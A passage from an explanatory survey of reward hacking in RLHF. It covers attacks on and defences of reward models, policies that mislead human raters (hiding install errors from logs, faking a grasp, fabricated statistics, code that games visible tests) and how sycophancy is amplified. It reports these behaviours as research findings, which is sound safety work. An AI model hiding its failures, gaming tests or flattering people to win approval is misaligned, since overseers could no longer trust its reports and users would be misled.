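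Their method partly explains this, because it rewarded the attacking policy for answers that the target scored highly and a second reward model scored low, so the search avoided errors the two shared. Training against several evaluators favors shared errors, because an answer must score well with most of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on school mathematics problems with several language models as evaluators. Late in training, their combined score kept rising while accuracy fell, apparently because the policy had found tricks that worked on all of them. How well errors transfer therefore depends on what the search rewards as well as on how similar the reward models are.

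The comparison is weaker in other respects. Many attacks on image classifiers use the network's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely. Reinforcement learning uses only scores and learns by trial and error. That makes the search slower but does not make the reward model safe, since Zhang and colleagues' method also needed only scores. Gradients do not guarantee success either. Tiwari and colleagues used them to look for text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. On one small reward model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. On a larger model from the same family it reached only 0.35, and on a third model it fell. But the third model rewarded nearly empty answers in ordinary training, so resistance to one kind of search does not reliably predict resistance to another.

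An adversarial image is usually meant to look unchanged to a person. A policy's answer doesn't have to resemble an original, so an answer that exploits the reward model's errors can be obviously strange.

An attack on a classifier also needs to succeed on only one image, whereas training changes how a policy answers every prompt. Training mostly reinforces habits that raise scores across many prompts, such as adding lists or writing at length. A string that earns a high score on only one prompt has little effect on the policy overall. This may be why the symptoms of overoptimization often look like mannerisms.

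The largest difference is the starting point. Suppose the starting policy would produce a piece of gibberish with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Making it almost certain would take a KL divergence of 69 nats. With β = 1, the gibberish would need to score 69 points higher than normal answers to outweigh the penalty, but with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, 1.4 points would be enough. In practice, the stronger barrier is that training reinforces only answers the policy produces, and the policy would never produce this one. It can reach such text only through a series of intermediate answers, each likely enough to appear and scored highly enough to be reinforced.

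Bukharin and colleagues compared their dedicated attackers with ordinary policies that they trained three times as long as was useful. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred an answer that human judges considered worse. The attackers succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model, and the overtrained policies in 18% to 24%. In a related test, many of the overtrained policy's answers were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary training thus searches for reward model errors much less effectively than a deliberate attack does, so tests against deliberate attackers exaggerate how quickly ordinary training will go wrong.

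### Defending a reward model

The simplest defence is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of models n grows, the results of training approach those of training on the average score across all such models, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, the policy ends up as good as one trained on correct scores. But adding models that share an error only brings the policy closer to exploiting it. This fits the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, whose ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors but still encouraged tricks such as unnecessary lists.

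Adversarial training uses an attack to improve the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of their attackers' answers with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary answer as better in each pair, and added the pairs to the human comparisons. They then trained a new reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was giving developers more time to stop training before quality fell.

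This defence used about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Adding far more than 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. Since the attack depends on disagreement between two reward models, it misses answers that both overrate. The new labels come from that disagreement and not from people, so they cannot correct a mistake that raters passed on to both models.

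In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and added an auditor, a small network that estimates the probability that an answer deserves its score. Its input is the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the reward model computes the score. They trained the auditor against a policy rewarded for scoring highly without being detected. They then froze the auditor and trained a new policy, reducing the reward for any answer the auditor flagged as suspicious.

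The activations contained information that the score did not. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's average scores for the two groups were almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.89, but the auditor gave the good answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model. In the table, a sycophantic answer abandons a correct claim when the user disagrees, and in a gamed coding task, the policy writes code to pass the visible tests without solving the general problem.

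| Training method | Sycophantic answers | Helpfulness score | Coding tasks gamed | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without a defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial training | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
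| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble reduced exploitation but lost some of the gain in helpfulness. Adversarial training lost less of it, and the auditor lost hardly any. Beigi and colleagues suggest that ensembles and adversarial training do worse on sycophancy and code gaming because both methods rely on reward models disagreeing or making independent errors, and models trained on the same data share its biases.

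Exploitation also spread from one task to another. A policy trained only to game coding tasks gave sycophantic answers 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%. An auditor trained on sycophancy could recognize padded answers fairly well, and vice versa, but auditors did little better than chance when they were trained on either of these tasks and tested on coding, or the reverse. A developer would therefore need examples of several kinds of exploit to train an auditor.

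Beigi and colleagues used examples of good answers that annotators had preferred and that had also passed a check against the correct result for the task. That check gave the auditor information about true quality beyond the ratings, which helps explain its success with sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so a reward model that scores such answers highly may be copying its raters. This outside information is hard to obtain for open-ended questions. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, so it suits developers who run their own.

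Freezing the auditor creates another fixed target, and a policy could in principle learn to write answers that both score highly and pass the auditor. Beigi and colleagues consider this unlikely in ordinary training, because the auditor has already faced a policy trained to evade it. Bukharin and colleagues' results support this view insofar as ordinary training searches much less aggressively than a deliberate attacker, but a longer training run or a more capable policy would test the auditor more severely.

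## Misleading human raters: what the experiments show

In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the raters to judge.

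In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the usual remedy for reward model error by continuing to collect comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour and updating the reward model with them. They found that this stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. It did not stop the robot hand from only appearing to grasp the object, because the grasp also looked successful to the people making the comparisons. Raters in these experiments watched clips of one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them.

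A policy can raise its human rating without improving its work in at least three ways. It can give a wrong answer that sounds right, which a person could refute but doesn't in the time available. It can hide its failures where the person has no way to check, as the robot hand did. It can also win approval by agreeing with the person, flattering them or reassuring them. More time helps raters who fall for a plausible argument, and a second camera helps those who cannot see the ball. Neither helps much when a rater enjoys being agreed with. Most experiments on misleading answers pay people to judge correctness, which gives them a reason to ignore flattery, so these experiments mainly measure the effects of the first two methods.

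### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of hiding. In their model, a policy's actions produce a sequence of events s with true quality G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a video from one angle or a log file. From this they form a belief about what might have happened, and they rate the average quality of those possibilities:

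G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the rater gives to the sequence s′ after seeing O(s). Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, so the reward model learns G_obs perfectly, apart from a constant, and there is no model error. They also assume that raters weigh the possibilities sensibly, so the only remaining error comes from the information raters are missing.

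In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, no attempt 0, a failure visible in the log −2, and a hidden failure −4. If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that leaves errors visible averages 4 points, and one that hides them averages 3.

A log with no message about the installation could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure rates this log at −0.8. The agent that hides errors gets an average rating of 4.6, compared with 4 for the honest agent, so training favours hiding. The honest agent gets the higher average rating only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

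Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if raters score it higher than the best possible policy and overestimate it by more. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.6 points. The definition does not require an intent to deceive.

Some installers print nothing when they succeed, and a more suspicious rater may take the silence to mean that the agent skipped the task. The agent can then earn a better rating by printing a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The rater underestimates the agent's work less, but the work is worse as a result.

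They prove that if each sequence of events always produces the same observation, these are the only two possibilities. A policy that is best according to the ratings but not in reality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

average rating − average quality = average overestimate − average underestimate

The best-rated policy has a higher rating and lower quality than the truly best policy, so its rating minus its quality is larger. This means the overestimate must be larger or the underestimate smaller.

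A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could sometimes correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. Training found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction cannot always work. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the developer cannot learn from comparisons how much the rater objects to suppression. Ratings would match true quality on average if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

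### Approval without correctness

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters could see everything they needed but had little time to use it. The question-answering task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too short for most people to read all of it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to test each program.

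Wen and colleagues used two reward models for question answering. The task-specific one was trained on verdicts that people had previously given, without a time limit, on answers with arguments. The general one was trained on data from ChatBotArena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers. The researchers trained the programming policy on the two simplest tests for each problem. All the policies were small, with about seven billion parameters each.

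The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which policy had written them:

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
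| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point fall for the general reward model. The last column is the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only for questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so an increase means that wrong outputs became more convincing. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss between two answers, but the comparison is a little unfair to the evaluators because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, which is an error whenever the policy is right.

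Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the policy's training, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also put in at least as much effort, using the full three minutes for arguments from before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

The evaluators' written explanations show what misled them. Both policies invented evidence, but the original policy's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. The trained policy made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained policy also defended the same answer throughout, while the original sometimes switched to defending the other answer partway through. The fallacies in the trained policy's arguments were harder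 to spot.

The trained policy's incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original policy's usually failed the first. In one case, the trained policy's program misled its evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original policy's attempt passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find. The trained policy also avoided the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first. It wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so its mistakes were hard to find even though evaluators could see the code. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests.

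Wen and colleagues trained comparison policies on true correctness. These policies did become more accurate, and they misled people far less. Evaluators judged the policies' answers to 160 of the questions. They generally found the arguments about the passages unconvincing and often chose "not sure".

### Stories cut short

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found that the training software had shown the question-answering policy only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened text contained enough information to answer each question, and for most questions it did not.

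The reward models were not given the story. Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument. The reward model therefore could not check whether the policy had chosen correctly, and the policy itself usually could not determine which answer was right. Training could still make the argument sound better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, regardless of their content.

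They then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had the policy reason before answering. Training reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning step but removed the full stories again. Accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but the original fall in accuracy as the reward rose also depended on the older model, the lack of reasoning, or both. Separating the effects of the model and the reasoning step would have taken more runs, each using eight graphics processors for about three days.

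Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their reanalysis does not show how often people would approve the repaired policy's wrong answers. A policy can become right more often while its wrong answers also become more convincing. The team also reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. That fault is less serious, but nobody has shown how much of the result it explains.

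In their reply, Wen and colleagues argue that popular training software often truncates text, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long documents. They also say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real raters with limited time cannot check every answer against a long source. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since many annotators do judge answers without opening the source. But the judges in the earlier studies the reply cites had other aids, such as markers showing which quotations appeared in the story. The reply is also less convincing about the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers about a document has good reason to let the policy read it.

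The measurements of the evaluators remain valid. People who could read the whole passage approved about two-thirds of the trained policies' wrong answers, compared with less than half before training, and were more confident in doing so. But the experiment shows what can happen when a policy cannot find the answer and its evaluator cannot check it but rewards a good argument anyway. It does not show that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large when the policy has the information it needs. The programming result is less open to this objection, though its training reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human ratings. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how much this experiment reveals about how often standard training leads to misleading answers.

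### Correct solutions that people cannot follow

People can also become worse at judging a policy's outputs when the policy was not rewarded for convincing them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model began to write longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually it wrote near-gibberish that still ended in the right answer.

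Seventy-five contractors judged solutions from different stages of training and from other versions of the model, and had 45 seconds for each. They made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and never learned whether they had been right. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training for correctness, particularly on problems the model could not solve reliably.

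A rising error rate among raters does not by itself show that a policy has learned to persuade, because confusing solutions can make people reject good work as well as accept bad work. The false positive rate in Wen and colleagues' study is therefore more informative than the overall error rate. Reasoning models trained on correctness show a similar loss of clarity. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they could follow different kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning scored 3.46, a summary of it 4.55, and correct reasoning generated by an algorithm 4.56. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the reasoning, which may differ from how well they could find a mistake in it.

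Kirchner and colleagues then tried to make solutions easier to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They also trained a larger model to play both a helpful role, in which it earned a high reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it earned a high reward for convincing but incorrect ones. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all previous rounds and repeated the process. The verifiers that worked best used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power.

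By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they judged solutions from before training, even though the model now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The sneaky solutions also changed, from early ones full of obvious mistakes to later ones that might contain a single error, such as translating one phrase into the wrong equation. In a pilot study, ten contractors caught fewer of the later ones, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

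These results are some of the best evidence that training a model to fool another model can also make it better at fooling people. The model learned to write sneaky solutions by training only against small verifiers, without human judgements, yet people also found those solutions harder to catch. The training setup contributed to this transfer, however. A prompt told the model to introduce a subtle flaw, and the verifiers learned from known correct answers, so crude tricks soon stopped working and subtle ones remained. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct, contractors' accuracy in judging its solutions did not improve significantly in the same pilot.

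### Choosing replies for their effect on people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on optimized persuasion, in which the researchers trained a reward model to predict changes in people's opinions. They asked nearly 77,000 UK adults how far they agreed with a political statement before and after a conversation with a language model. The model tried to persuade most participants, but not those in a control group.

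The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 of these conversations. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one that the reward model scored as most persuasive. This is best-of-n sampling with predicted belief change as the score. With n = 12, the KL divergence is about 1.6 nats per reply, so the optimization is mild.

For two versions of the open model Llama 3.1, selecting replies with the reward model moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller version, with eight billion parameters, had shifted opinions by about 6 points. With the selection it shifted them by about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and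 colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for selecting among them to make much difference.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Replies chosen by the reward model contained more factual claims overall, and across the study, conversations with more claims changed opinions more. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so few people could have checked every claim.

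The experiment demonstrates persuasion in the ordinary sense, but it does not directly measure rater error, because political opinions often have no correct answer and participants were not grading the chatbot's work. It does show that a reward model that predicts people's reactions can identify replies that persuade new people, and that accuracy can fall even though nobody rewarded falsehood.

### Explanations and soft corrections

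An explanation can make people more willing to accept an answer without making them much better at judging it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more AI answers when they saw reasoning or explanations. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Those who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. Those who saw a summary of the reasoning accepted 58.5%, and 43.6% of those were wrong. With 25 people in each condition, small differences between conditions are unreliable, and the percentages also depend on how many of the answers shown were wrong. Nobody had optimized these explanations to win raters' approval, so the results suggest how much approval a policy could gain just by learning to give long explanations.

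Pleasing raters is harder to isolate, because a pleasing answer may still contain the accurate information. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested what people learn when a language model corrects a false statement. Participants rated the statement's accuracy on a five-point scale, read the model's response and rated the statement again. Many responses corrected the statement indirectly or mixed the correction with agreement, and most of these forms of correction did not reliably make it clear to people that the statement was false. A reader might still believe the statement even if a fact-checker would find no error in the response. A policy that gets higher ratings by softening bad news could cause the same misunderstanding without making anything up.

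*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured both satisfaction and misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating of five, a 48% increase. When tested as a shopping assistant, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements. The higher ratings show that evaluators liked these answers better, but unlike Wen and colleagues' false positive rates, they do not show how many evaluators believed something untrue.

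### Helping people judge

If raters fail because an answer conceals something, an opponent who points it out should help. In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant and judge were both people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, so hiding is a problem in arguments about texts as well as in videos and logs.

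*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before the debate, so that their existing knowledge would not be counted as a benefit of it. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. In most settings, debate did not produce similar gains for weaker language models, and it sometimes made them less accurate. Developers who replace human judges with a weaker model therefore cannot assume that debate will help it in the same way.

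Even after a successful debate, the human judges were wrong about two times in five. Assistance also looks less useful when the model is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people could consult a highly accurate model, and some also received structured help with judging its answers. The second study allowed unrestricted internet searches. In both studies, people who received the structured help were no more accurate overall than those who only consulted the model. Debate's advantage in earlier work came from settings where the consultant was wrong half the time. When a model is wrong less often, raters have fewer reasons to doubt it and fewer mistakes to practise on.

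## How raters' biases pass into reward models

A reward model learns its raters' mistakes, so a policy can exploit a human weakness through the reward model. For example, if raters tend to approve of answers that agree with the user, the reward model will score such answers higher, and training will make them more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process mathematically. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In the first stage, raters' biased comparisons give agreement a higher average reward. In the second, optimizing for that reward makes agreeing answers more common. Like Lang and colleagues, they assume unlimited comparisons, so the bias in their reward model comes from the raters rather than a shortage of data.

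### From biased comparisons to a biased score

For a given prompt, divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between the two groups reveal which group raters prefer. For each such pair, take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average of these log-odds equals the gap in reward:

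average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting = average log-odds that raters choose agreement

Suppose that in any pair of answers, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 62% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are about 0.5, so the reward model scores the agreeing answer about half a point higher.

The share of comparisons that agreement wins does not always predict whether the reward model will score agreement or correction higher on average. Suppose raters prefer nine in ten agreeing answers to a correction 70% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that they choose it only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of raters choosing it are −0.16, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

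Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief, which is most likely when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They therefore conjecture, but did not test, that a reward model will be more sycophantic if people rate answers to their own prompts than if independent annotators rate them. Users' thumbs ratings, which helped train GPT-4o, are of the first kind.

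### How optimization amplifies the gap

Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the false belief. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, where r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty, and let M_correct be the same average over the corrections. In the optimal policy, the share of agreeing answers is

new share = p·M_agree / (p·M_agree + (1 − p)·M_correct)

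Shapira and colleagues measure optimization strength as 1/β in the notation used here, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimization. Suppose 30% of answers agree at the start, and every agreeing answer has a reward of 1.0 and every correction 0.5. At strength 1, the agreeing answers have a weight of 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and the corrections 0.7 × e^0.5 = 1.15, so agreement rises to 41%. At strength 3, the weights are 6.03 and 3.14, and agreement rises to 66%, although the raters' preference for agreement is still only 62 to 38.

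The effect also depends on how often the starting policy agrees with the user. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise agreement to 1.6% at strength 1 and 4.3% at strength 3. Optimization has little agreement to amplify when the starting policy gives the correct answer a high probability whatever the user says.

A more general formula covers any bounded property g of an answer, such as its length or how strongly it agrees:

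change in average g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance and the average are both over the starting policy's answers. When optimization is weak, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, so agreement increases if the starting policy's agreeing answers tend to get higher rewards. In the example, the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105. The approximation therefore gives a rise of about one percentage point at strength 0.1, which is nearly exact.

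Strong optimization can reverse the direction of the shift, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards. Suppose agreeing answers always get a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections get 0 and the other 5% are excellent and get 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and its share of answers rises from 30% to 37% at strength 1. At strength 2 it falls to 13%, because the few excellent corrections dominate. Best-of-n sampling works similarly, but it depends on how an answer's score ranks among the policy's other answers, not on the size of the score.

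The same mathematics gives the smallest correction that stops agreement from increasing, which is a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 points returns agreement to 30%. However, the developer needs a way to detect such answers, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false belief through what it leaves out.

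### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the policy's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

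They then applied best-of-n sampling to a separate policy. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Optimization made the policy more truthful on most prompts and less truthful on a large minority. The experiment supports the second stage of the theory better than the first, because nobody asked people which answers they preferred. Some of the reward gaps may have come from errors in the reward model, and others from style, since the instructions that produced agreement also asked for support and those that produced corrections asked for accuracy.

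Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had earlier looked for the bias in human choices. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A simple statistical model predicted the annotators' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that annotators would choose an answer, though not always the best. They were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

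No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimization can enlarge a small preference. If agreeing answers won 56% of comparisons, the reward gap would be 0.24, and optimization at strength 3 would raise their share from 30% to 47%.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared corrections with highly persuasive sycophantic answers. The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The crowdworkers were judging responses to someone else's mistaken belief and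 could not look anything up, so the test measured whether a good argument could mislead them, not whether they enjoyed being agreed with.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-n sampling reduced others. In a test with the hardest misconceptions, the researchers instructed a policy to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers from it, and kept the one with the highest score. About 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the evaluator always preferred the truth. The reward model therefore failed to reward truthful answers reliably, rather than consistently rewarding false ones.

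### When agreement is the right answer

Agreement is often correct, so a preference for it need not be a bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both the validity of users' claims and how strongly each answer endorsed them. They compared three datasets. HH-RLHF contains the choices of crowdworkers who judged answers as if the requests were their own. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less so:

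| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement involved claims that deserved it, which weakens the simple explanation that models flatter because raters like flattery. But Chatbot Arena's users strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions. The gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot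 Arena (16.3% versus 7.8%) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9% versus 12.5%).

These results leave two ways for a reward model to become sycophantic. It can copy raters who endorse false claims, as in part of the Chatbot Arena data. It can also overgeneralize from raters who correctly endorse true claims, learning to reward agreement even when the claim is false. In the second case the raters made no mistake, so people might reject the sycophantic answers that the reward model scores highly.

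### Length

The source of a reward model's preference for long answers is harder to determine. Longer answers may contain more useful information. Raters may take length itself as a sign of effort or thoroughness, which is rater error. Or the reward model may keep adding points for length after raters would have stopped, which is model error.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. But in the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred answers were only slightly longer, averaging 956 characters against 940 for rejected ones. Raters may still care about length, because the two answers in a pair may be similarly long. The small gap does mean that the data offer little guidance about answers several times longer.

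Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated length from information in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite answers with redundant phrases. They made similar pairs for lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Automatic evaluators chose the wordier version about 60% of the time, and reward models often disagreed with people about which version was better. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated positively with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36) but negatively with people's (−0.12), so people on average slightly disliked these features when they came without any other improvement.

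Lists were an exception. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models' preferences differed from people's on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, annotators had shown no preference for lists, yet the trained policy filled its answers with them. The same habit can therefore come from raters in one system and from the reward model in another. Jargon shows how a reward model can learn the wrong preference from its data. Annotators chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it had other strengths, but when jargon was the main difference, the reward models' preferences differed from people's on more than half the pairs.

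The evidence on length suggests that model error accounts for a large share of the bias toward longer answers, at least for pure padding, but it does not show the exact share. Measuring that would require people and reward models to judge answers that contain the same information at many different lengths, including some longer than any in the training data.

Developers have tried to remove length bias, with uneven success. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score, even though some of the reward models were trained to avoid length bias. One attempted correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

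Successfully correcting one bias can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. If confident wording sways raters, removing padding this way may replace a flaw people can see with unwarranted confidence that misleads them.

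Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out that correcting one bias in a reward model has introduced another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers that the policy writes after optimizing against the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

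### A reward model trained to predict persuasion

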